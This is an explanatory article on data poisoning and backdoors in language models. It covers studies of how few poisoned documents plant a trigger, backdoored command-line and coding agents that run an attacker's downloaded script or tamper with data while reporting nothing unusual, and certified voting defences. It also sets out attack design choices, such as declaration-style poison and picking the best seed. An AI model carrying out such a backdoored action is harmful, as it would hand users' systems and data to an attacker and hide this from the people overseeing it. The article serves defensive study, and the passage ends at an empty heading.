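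Clean training also made one of the backdoors more precise. In tests just after poisoning, some strings that resembled the trigger also made Pythia switch to German. Clean training quickly corrected most of these mistakes, while the real trigger lost its effect more slowly. Someone testing the model would then be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

In fine-tuning, clean data could remove the backdoor almost completely. Fine-tuning Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones reduced its attack success rate (ASR) to nearly zero.

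The researchers also tried training directly against the planted behaviour, using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought Pythia's close to zero. This was an easy test for the defence because the researchers knew exactly which behaviour to train against. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may have no such examples.

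### Simple behaviour and small models

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does limited harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for more complex backdoors, such as ones that bypass a model's safety training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much harder behaviour and got a much weaker result. They planted 2,500 documents to make an agent run an attacker's command, but after the full training process it did so on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each.

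That comparison also depends on whether we count documents or tokens. The 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens, not many more than the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. Souly and colleagues kept the average document length the same throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more. Anthropic points out that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the training data could make that page longer.

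The models were also small by 2026 standards, and their training was short for their size. The poisoning study used at most 40 tokens per parameter. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers often train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter when they expect heavy use, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter. In a training set that large, the 250 documents would be 0.00002% of the tokens, about an eighth of the smallest share in the poisoning study.

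Some evidence comes from larger models, but with a much larger dose. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models that were deliberately trained with harmless triggers that switch the output to French or German. The triggers worked more than 98% of the time in the models with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. But each trigger took 25,600 poisoned samples, about 100 times as many as 250, so the result doesn't show that a small dose would work in models of that size.

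### Getting the poison into the training data

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to get them included, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing enough of them.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training set. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and about 5.5% of those passed the developer's filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data.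 Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider posting on that scale feasible with automation.

However, the two results together don't show that 250 ordinary comments would plant a backdoor. The simulated comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain fewer than 10,000 words, far less poison than in the gibberish experiment. The type of text also matters, because some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims that one company's products were better than another's.

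Graf and colleagues also trained models on such claims, using the same percentages of poison for each model size. Poison at 0.001% made the smallest model (65 million parameters) choose the favoured company 3 percentage points more often, and the largest (1.3 billion) 11.2 points more often. The largest model trained on 20 times as much text, so its training data contained 20 times as much poison. Its larger increase is consistent with the amount of poison mattering more than its share, although large models may also learn more from each example. After fine-tuning on clean data, the effect shrank to about 2 points in both models.

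### Count and share in later studies

The most direct follow-up is *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), which used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that makes an agent take a hidden extra action. The study varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor worked, but the threshold was higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the study's standard of a 90% attack success rate (ASR). Runs in which exactly 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data also fell short. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

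Near the threshold, attack success depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs on the same data, differing only in seed, reached almost the same training error but had attack success rates (ASRs) ranging from 23% to 99.7%. A single run at each dose would therefore give a misleading estimate of how much poison is needed.

The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Pallakonda and colleagues found that when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models took the hidden action on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to plant the behaviour and enough clean ones to keep it from appearing without the trigger.

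Other backdoors need far fewer poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) measured how many it takes to poison an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people add to a finished model. The attack had a detectable effect with 15 poisoned examples, and it worked about half the time with 19 and more than 90% of the time with 23. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout. Across these experiments, the number needed ranges from about 20 to about 1,000. It varies greatly with the planted behaviour and the training method, though it may hardly change with the amount of clean data.

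No one has yet fully explained why clean data dilutes the poison so little. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the extra clean text. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour faster during fine-tuning, although Google's Gemma 2 models probably showed the opposite pattern. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the amount of clean text made little difference even among models of the same size.

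Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation by calculating how strong a trigger, α, a single artificial neuron needs when a share π of its data is poisoned. If the model can only use fixed features of its input, α is proportional to π^(−1/2), so an attacker who cuts the poisoned share to a hundredth needs a trigger 10 times as strong. If the model learns its own features, as modern networks do, α is proportional to π^(−1/4), and the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. Feature learning therefore makes dilution less of a problem for the attacker but doesn't remove it. Under this theory, the 22-fold fall in share in the 250-document study would require a trigger about twice as strong, but the same trigger worked at every model size.

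The percentage remains useful for measuring general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how corrupted training data worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text, with no trigger involved. They compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on clean text and found that the relative increase roughly follows

P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C × ε^a,

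where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, the increase is 5%. At comparable points in training, both C and a were higher for larger models. The poisoned shares were larger than in the backdoor studies, because a few hundred documents that can plant a backdoor may have no visible effect on a model's average performance.

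## Poison that survives later training: backdoored command-line agents

Developers usually train a pre-trained model further, on data they choose, before releasing it. An attacker who can only post text on the web cannot control that later training. Hu and colleagues, a team mostly from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether a backdoor planted in pre-training can survive it. They pre-trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained each model to be a command-line agent, using only clean data.

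A command-line agent takes a request in ordinary language, such as "find the largest files on this disk", and writes a command for the computer to run. The backdoor made the agent write a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the same backdoor could be used to copy files and later to delete them.

### Triggers and poisoned documents

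The researchers tried two triggers. One was a row of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", chosen to represent a company the attacker wants to target. An employee of that company might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not have to do anything more once the model was in use. The researchers invented all the paths in the experiment.

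The poison also took two forms. Demonstrations were imitation conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the attacker's command. Declarations stated the link between trigger and command as fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the documents on thousands of topics and in dozens of styles. At 0.1% of the training data, the declarations came to roughly 500,000 short documents.

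Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the finished 4-billion-parameter agents, the path trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.7% with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations, counting a request as a success if any of 32 runs produced the command. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of replying, which later conversations can overwrite, while declarations teach something closer to a belief, which the clean training never contradicts. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. All ASRs below for these agents are for declarations.

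### Four training stages

After pre-training, each model went through supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 example answers, nearly half of them about terminal commands. This stage also taught the models the chat format, meaning the markers that separate a user's request from the reply. The attacker didn't know this format, and none of the poisoned documents used it.

The third stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO). The researchers trained the model on 9,369 pairs of replies to make the safer reply in each pair more likely. The last stage was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model tried each of 200 terminal tasks many times, software checked the results, and training made the better attempts more likely.

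Hu and colleagues tested for the backdoor after every training stage, because any stage could weaken it or make it appear. Testing only after pre-training could miss a backdoor that appears only once the model has learned to hold a conversation, and testing only at the end would not show which stage had removed a backdoor.

For each trigger, the researchers wrote about 1,000 new requests and ran each one 32 times. A run counted as a success only if the answer contained the complete command with the attacker's address, not just the address. They scored the text without running the commands. As a check, Claude Haiku 4.5 read samples of the successful answers and judged that 98.5% of the commands for the path trigger and 93.7% of those for the rare string would have worked.

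### Results by model size and stage

The table shows pass@32, the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 runs produced the attacker's command. Each figure averages three models trained with different random seeds, and the last column gives the lowest and highest of the three values.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After GRPO | Range after GRPO |
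|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

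Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor much more visible. Right after pre-training, the path trigger worked on 1.3% of requests in one of the 4-billion-parameter models and 85.0% in another. By the end of training, it worked on between 87.9% and 96.7% of requests in all three. A developer who tested the 1.3% model before fine-tuning would have had little reason to worry about the backdoor.

Safety training hardly changed the results. A likely reason is that the safety examples were unrelated to the trigger, so they didn't discourage the planted command. By contrast, in the 250-document study, 100,000 clean examples almost completely removed a backdoor from Llama. Hu and colleagues used more clean examples than that and trained on them five times. But the Llama backdoor came from a small number of fine-tuning examples, while theirs came from about half a million pre-training documents, so the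 amount of clean data can't explain the difference by itself.

The path trigger also worked on paths the models had never seen. After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter models scored 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents. They had evidently learned to respond to the company's name in a path, so a defender could not rely on a list of the poisoned paths to find the trigger.

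The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because the requests also differed. The path appeared in requests to set up a system. In the paper's example, the request tells the agent to use a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a natural response. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking when files had last changed, and the researchers deliberately removed requests to download or install anything. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers. Testing the rare string in setup requests, or the path in file-checking tasks, would help separate the two effects.

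### From 32 tries to one

A pass@32 of 92.7% doesn't mean that the agent obeys the attacker 92.7% of the time. If every request had the same chance p of producing the command on a single run, then

1 − (1 − p)^32 = 0.927

and p would be only about 7.9%. This is the lowest average that fits the result. If the chance varies between requests, the average has to be higher, because extra successes on a request that has already succeeded once add nothing to pass@32. At the other extreme, the agent could produce the command every time on 92.7% of requests and never on the rest, and the average would then be 92.7%.

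The paper's appendix gives the actual single-run rates, pass@1, which come from the same runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 after GRPO | Single-run rate if all requests were alike | Measured pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
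| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

For the largest models and the path trigger, the true rate is more than six times the minimum. An employee who makes one request containing that trigger has about an even chance of getting the attacker's command. With the rare string, the chance on one run is below 2%, but the successes are concentrated in a small share of requests. Among requests that produced the command at least once, it appeared in about 17% of runs (1.8 divided by 10.5).

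Hu and colleagues chose pass@32 because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is a good reason to count repeated tries, but their test repeats the same request 32 times, while different users will usually make different requests. If an agent has a single-run rate of 1.8% and encounters the rare string in 32 different requests, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.982^32, or about 44%. The pass@32 figure of 10.5% is much lower because the attack failed on every try for most of the test requests.

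Pass@32 can also hide a change between training stages. For the 1.7-billion-parameter models and the path trigger, GRPO reduced pass@1 by about a fifth, from 13.6% to 10.9%, but reduced pass@32 by only about 7%, from 56.0% to 51.9%. A request that used to succeed in ten of 32 runs and now succeeds in five still counts as a success under pass@32. To find out whether a defence weakens a backdoor, testers need pass@1 as well.

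### Control tests

An agent might produce a dangerous command without having been poisoned. To check for this, Hu and colleagues trained one clean model of each size with the same methods and gave it the requests containing the triggers. None of the clean models produced the attacker's command. This control was easy to pass, since the attacker's address wasn't in the clean models' training data. It confirms that the command came from the poison, but it doesn't show how often a clean agent would download and run a script from some other address when asked to set up a system.

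When given 300 ordinary terminal requests without a trigger, none of the poisoned models produced the command after any of the later training stages. A stricter control reused the tasks from the rare-string test but replaced the trigger with a harmless identifier. The poisoned models then produced the command in at most 0.06% of runs, compared with 1.8% for the 4-billion-parameter models with the real trigger. The smallest models produced it in only about 0.1% of runs with the real trigger, so the evidence that they respond specifically to the trigger is weaker.

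The paper has no equally strict control for the path trigger, which would use the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. We therefore know that the backdoor stays inactive on unrelated requests, but not whether it would also activate for users at other companies. The answer matters to an attacker who wants to hit one target and to a tester hoping to find the backdoor by chance.

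Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poison. On five standard tests of common sense and school science, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models, including those trained on demonstrations, averaged 58.5% after pre-training, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After GRPO, the agents poisoned with declarations got the first word of a terminal command right 67.2% of the time and matched the whole reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean agent.

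Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run than to rely on filtering the training data, because nobody can guarantee that the data are clean. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to produce a command, which a company can block, run in an isolated environment or send to a person for approval. A tester can measure such a check without knowing the trigger, by counting the harmful commands it stops and the harmless ones it blocks by mistake.

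### Equal amounts of poison, larger models

All three model sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a 0.1% poisoning rate gave each about 100 million poisoned tokens. Pass@32 for the path trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as model size increased. The amount of poison can't explain this rise, and Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

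In the 250-document study, by contrast, the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor was about the same for every model size. The two findings are compatible, because the 250-document study looked for the smallest dose that works, while the other finding is about how strong the effect is at a single large dose. Neither supports the idea that larger models are safer because they train on more text.

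The models also differed in how much training they received relative to their size. All of them trained on the same data, which came to about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. The experiment can't show how much this difference contributed.

The researchers also ran smaller doses, with less training data for the smaller models so that each had about 25 tokens per parameter. In these runs, success did not rise steadily with model size. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, pass@32 after GRPO was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Success rose with model size only in the main runs at 0.1%, although the researchers write that it did so in every configuration.

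The 20.8% is also odd because it is more than twice the best result from the three 1.7-billion-parameter models in the main experiment, which saw about ten times as many poisoned documents. The middle model's smaller training set may have helped the attack, since its poison was less diluted than the largest model's. But each of the smaller doses had only one run, and in the main experiment, the middle models' results with this trigger ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% when only the random seed changed. The largest model's results are similarly noisy, with a slightly higher rate at 2,500 documents (1.4%) than at 50,000 (0.8%), a difference of six requests in a test of 1,000.

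No run with 250 documents produced the command, and 2,500 documents had little or no effect, although those 2,500 contained about as much text as the 250 gibberish documents. Making an agent write one exact command after three further stages of training seems much harder than making a model produce gibberish.

The 92.7% result therefore applies to an attacker who can plant documents on a very large scale. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted web comment gets into a training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 380 million pages to place 500,000 documents, and they considered up to a million pages feasible. An attacker who controls whole websites might do better. It would still help to know how well the path trigger works at smaller doses, but Hu and colleagues tested no amount between 250 documents and the full 500,000 for the largest model.

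The results may also differ for production models, which are far larger than the models tested. Many developers add a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which the model trains on more high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues don't know how that stage would affect the backdoor. They also tested only a fixed command, so the results may not apply to a backdoor that writes a different vulnerability into each program it edits.

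### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints

An attacker can avoid having to get into pre-training data by poisoning something that developers download later, such as a fine-tuning dataset or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters). Many people publish fine-tuned versions of open models, and a company might download one because it is good at programming. *Trained to betray*, a November post by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), describes how both kinds of download can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. The post comes from Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

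Three of its contributors also worked with Northeastern University on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of poisoned checkpoints. The researchers assume an attacker who fine-tunes an open model, controls all of the training data and methods, and then publishes the result. The attacker has no control over who uses the published model or how. They tested two models with three harnesses, the programs that give a coding agent its tools and carry out its actions. The backdoors they planted were meant to expose the user's data, tamper with it or make it unavailable.

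The attack has two stages. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on records of coding sessions, some of them poisoned. In the poisoned records, the agent read the trigger through a tool, for example in a file, and then took the attacker's action. The researchers could pair these with nearly identical records that had no trigger and no harmful action, to teach the model to respond only to the trigger. This fine-tuning made the model worse at ordinary programming, so they then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which restored most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor.

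Syros and colleagues report two rates. For the attack success rate, an attempt counts as a success only if the harness accepts the attacker's action. The false-trigger rate is the chance that the model takes that action without the trigger. An attacker wants a high success rate, and also a false-trigger rate close to zero because someone will soon notice a backdoor that goes off at random.

The highest attack success rate was 96.2%, a single-run rate for the best configuration. The 50.9% single-run rate from poisoned pre-training is a closer comparison than the 92.7% rate, which allows 32 tries. Even so, the attackers had very different powers. The pre-training attacker could only add text to a huge training set, while the fine-tuning attacker controlled the whole fine-tuning process.

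Some of the poisoned models did better than the clean original on standard programming tests. In the pre-training study, capability scores simply did not reveal the backdoor, but here they could lead a company to choose a backdoored model over the clean one.

The attack may be visible in the reasoning that the models write out before acting. The researchers found that the backdoor almost stopped working unless they also trained the model to mention the trigger in that reasoning. Someone who read the full reasoning might notice the mention, but someone who read only the agent's final message might miss the attack, because the agent can finish the requested task and report nothing else.

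With poisoned pre-training, the result depended heavily on the random seed, and the attacker can't choose which model the developer ends up with. But an attacker who publishes a checkpoint can train several models, measure the backdoor in each and release only the one where it works best. An average over seeds would understate this danger, so a tester should also look at the seed where the backdoor works best.

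The company that downloads the checkpoint may train it further on its own data, which could remove the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied a wide range of agent backdoors planted by fine-tuning and found that further fine-tuning erased some, weakened others and left some intact. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tested coding agents through clean fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and its results suggest that whether a backdoor survives depends partly on how the attacker trained it. A company therefore can't assume that its own training has removed a backdoor, and testing the original checkpoint doesn't show how the retrained model will behave.

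## A guarantee by voting: proving resistance to poisoned examples

Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort its emails, and testers try to make it misfile one email by planting 15 examples in the training data. They try hundreds of different sets of 15, and none works. This shows only that their own attacks fail, and someone else may have a better one. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) compare research on poisoning defences to a game of cat and mouse, in which stronger attacks quickly break each new defence.

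A mathematical proof can rule out every attack up to a certain size, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The certified radius of a prediction is the largest number of poisoned training examples that provably cannot change the prediction.

Attack tests give an upper bound on the size of the smallest successful attack, and proofs give a lower bound. If an attack with 40 planted examples succeeds, the smallest successful attack needs at most 40. If the certified radius is 15, the smallest successful attack needs at least 16. Together, these results place the minimum between 16 and 40 but don't determine its exact value.

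### How the vote works

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the first guarantee of this kind against attackers who can add or remove any training examples they like. The method splits the training data into parts by a fixed rule and trains a separate classifier on each part. Every classifier then votes on a new image, and the method chooses the class with the most votes.

The splitting rule must depend only on the example. Levine and Feizi added up each image's pixel values, divided the sum by the number of parts and used the remainder to choose the part. If they had assigned images to the parts in rotation, one extra image at the start would have moved all the others into different parts. They also sorted the images within each part and fixed the random seed, so that training on the same part always produces the same classifier.

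An attacker who inserts or removes one example therefore changes one part, which affects one classifier and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up. The leader loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then

certified radius = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 0 if the leader would win a tie and 1 if it would lose one.

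Suppose 50 classifiers vote on an email, with 38 votes for "invoice", 8 for "advertising" and 4 for other categories, so "invoice" leads by 30. Changing 15 votes can at worst produce a tie at 23 votes each. If ties go to "invoice", the certified radius is 15. If ties go to "advertising", it is 14, because "invoice" would still lead by 24 to 22 after 14 changes. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of no more than 25, half the number of classifiers.

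Altering an existing example counts as two changes because it is the same as removing one example and inserting another, possibly in a different part. A radius of 15 therefore covers 15 inserted emails but only seven altered ones.

The company can calculate the radius without clean data by counting the votes of the classifiers it has, even if some were trained on poisoned examples. If an attacker planted no more than 15 examples, the clean data are within 15 changes of the actual data, and classifiers trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. The company can't tell from the votes whether the attacker planted more than 15.

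### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee that extends at least that far. Recent work on adapting pre-trained models, such as *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025), also uses this measure.

Levine and Feizi tested their method on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. With 50 parts, the vote was right on 70.16% of the test images, while the individual classifiers averaged 56.39%. Ordinary networks trained on all the photographs already scored above 90%. The median certified radius was nine, meaning that for half of the test images the vote was right and inserting or removing up to nine training photographs could not change it.

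Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, repeated the experiment and reported certified accuracy at several radii. The table contains zeros because no guarantee can extend beyond a radius of half the number of classifiers.

| Insertions or removals | Certified accuracy, 50 parts | Certified accuracy, 250 parts |
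|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary accuracy) | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| 10 | 46.4% | 44.3% |
| 20 | 19.4% | 34.0% |
| 30 | 0% | 25.8% |
| 40 | 0% | 19.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 13.6% |

With 250 parts instead of 50, each classifier learns from about 200 photographs instead of 1,000. Ordinary accuracy falls by 14 percentage points, but the guarantee covers larger attacks. Fifty parts is the better choice for someone who expects at most ten planted examples, and 250 is better for someone who expects 20.

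The loss in accuracy depends on how many examples the task requires. Recognising handwritten digits is much easier than recognising photographs. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 digits, Wang and colleagues used 1,200 parts of about 50 digits each and still got 95.8% ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy was 92.1% at 100 changes and 61.8% at 400.

Levine and Feizi also considered a weaker attacker, who can change the labels of training images but not the images themselves. All the classifiers can then learn general visual features from the full set of images and use the labels only for the last step. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this raised ordinary accuracy from 44.5% to 89.0%, and the median radius was 392 changed labels.

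All these figures assume the attacker can choose a different set of changes for each test image. In practice, the attacker has to use one poisoned training set for all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate how many predictions a single attack can change. The difference between the two settings can be small. For one change to the CIFAR-10 training set, with 50 parts, Wang and colleagues found that at least 68.8% of predictions would stay correct under any single attack, compared with 67.9% when the attacker can choose a new change for every image.

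### Getting more from each vote

Wang and colleagues improved the guarantee by letting the parts overlap. They used up to 32 times as many classifiers and gave each example to 32 of them. A planted example can therefore affect 32 classifiers, but those classifiers rarely all vote for the leading class, so the example can do less damage than the basic calculation allows. At ten changes, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, but training took about 32 times as much computation.

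Rezaei and colleagues added a second round of voting. In the email example, four classifiers chose neither "invoice" nor "advertising", and the basic method ignores them. In a run-off, each of them votes for whichever of the two leading categories it scored higher. If all four favour "invoice", the lead grows from 30 to 34. The proof becomes more complicated because the attacker can also try to get a different category into the run-off. On its own, the second round raises certified accuracy by up to about three to five percentage points and requires no extra training. When they also trained 32 classifiers on each of the 50 parts and combined their scores, certified accuracy at 20 changes reached 47.6%, compared with 27.5% for 16 classifiers per part.

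A third approach is to train each classifier to the same accuracy with less data. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) used data augmentation, a common technique that automatically varies the training images. The classifiers then needed about half as many CIFAR-10 photographs for the same accuracy, so they could split the training set into twice as many parts. This roughly doubled the number of changes the guarantee could cover.

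According to the conjecture in the paper's title, if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. Splitting the data into parts of n examples gives N/n votes, so voting is already within a constant factor of this limit. The researchers proved the conjecture for several simplified tasks but not in general.

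The basic certificate is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one planted example is enough to take over a classifier. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each classifier can withstand. If the classifiers are robust, splitting the training data into a few large parts can then give a stronger guarantee than splitting it into many small ones. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a method for certifying a model trained in the ordinary way, without voting.

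### From labels to sentences

A language model produces a sequence of tokens, and each token affects those that follow. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the sequence, and then vote on the next. The radius for the whole answer is the smallest radius among its tokens, so one close vote weakens the guarantee for everything after it.

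However, many changes to a sentence are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, which means that no token changes, from validity, which means that the attacker can't produce a specified harmful output. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply, with ten votes for "Please", eight for "Kindly" and two for "Hello". Changing two votes is enough to make "Kindly" win. But to make a harmful word with no votes win outright, the attacker must change seven, because taking six from the two leading words produces at best a three-way tie at six.

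In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100 and used each part to fine-tune a copy of a small open model with 1 billion parameters. Each model had to choose the right tool for a request from about 150 tools. The median radius was 249, almost the maximum possible with 500 models. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't give the accuracy of a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown.

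The radius and the accuracy are also separate figures. At least half of the test requests had a radius of 249 or more, and a third of the answers were wrong. Depending on how many of the wrong answers had a radius that large, certified accuracy at that radius could be anywhere from 17% to 67%.

Running 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them all at once would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share the rest of the calculation, which made answers about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

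The guarantees for ordinary conversation are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preference data into 20 parts and trained a model on each with direct preference optimisation. For the 1-billion-parameter model, one change to the data could not affect the first token of 94.6% of replies, but the guaranteed part of a reply averaged only about six tokens, and half a token with nine changes. The guarantee against one specified harmful reply was more useful, covering about 21 tokens with one change and nine tokens with nine changes.

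Voting on whole phrases is faster than voting on every token, but harmless differences in wording can split the vote. *SMSR* (2026) shows this problem in agents that store and reuse memories. Honest answers were worded in many different ways, while answers that followed a planted memory were all alike. The attack succeeded in 14 of 15 scenarios when the system counted identical wordings, but in only two when it counted what the answers recommended, using the same runs.

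Ghitu and Wicker also ran an attack test, which shows that a defence can work without a guarantee. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data to make a model mention a chosen subject after a trigger. With 20 parts, that much poison reaches every part, so the certificate covers none of it. Even so, voting reduced the attack's effect in every comparison. In the worst case for the single model, the trigger made it mention Tesla 48.9 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and voting reduced this to 5.7 points. This is good evidence that voting works against this attack, but another attack with the same amount of poison might still succeed.

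### Certifying against 250 documents

In pre-training experiments, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. A certificate against 250 insertions requires a lead of 500 votes, or 501 if the leader would lose a tie. That takes at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all agree. If the lead is 60% of the total, as in the email example, it takes about 834.

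The largest model in that study had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that data among 500 models would give each one 520 million tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of the smallest model in the study. Training all 500 would take about a five-hundredth of the computation used for the large model, because computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. But 500 very weak language models can't match the abilities of a strong one by voting.

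The developer could instead give each of the 500 models 260 billion tokens of its own. That would take 130 trillion tokens and 500 times the computing, and the developer would then have to run all 500 large models to produce each token of an answer. Nobody has shown that the Lethal Dose Conjecture applies to language models. If it does, other defences would face much the same limit, because a capable model needs such a large share of the available text.

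A smaller vote might still stop the attack in practice. With ten models, an attacker would have to take over about half of them, with only about 50 documents for each. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few at every model size they tried. Stopping the attack would still be a reasonable expectation rather than a guarantee, because a vote of ten can certify resistance to no more than five changes.

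Voting is much more practical for fine-tuning, because a pre-trained model can learn a narrow task from a few examples. In the tool experiment, 100 examples per model were enough to beat the untuned model. Voting is also practical for ordinary classifiers such as spam filters. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) split 1.28 million images into 16 parts and made each network narrower to suit its smaller share of the data. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for a single large network, but classifying the test images took nearly six times as long. With 16 classifiers, the radius can't exceed eight.

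A company could also split its data by contributor. One dishonest contributor would then affect only one vote, however many examples they submitted, and the radius would be measured in contributors instead of examples. This would work only if attackers couldn't easily open extra accounts. Wang and Feizi mention a related method that splits data by collection date to guard against brief attacks.

### What the certificate leaves out

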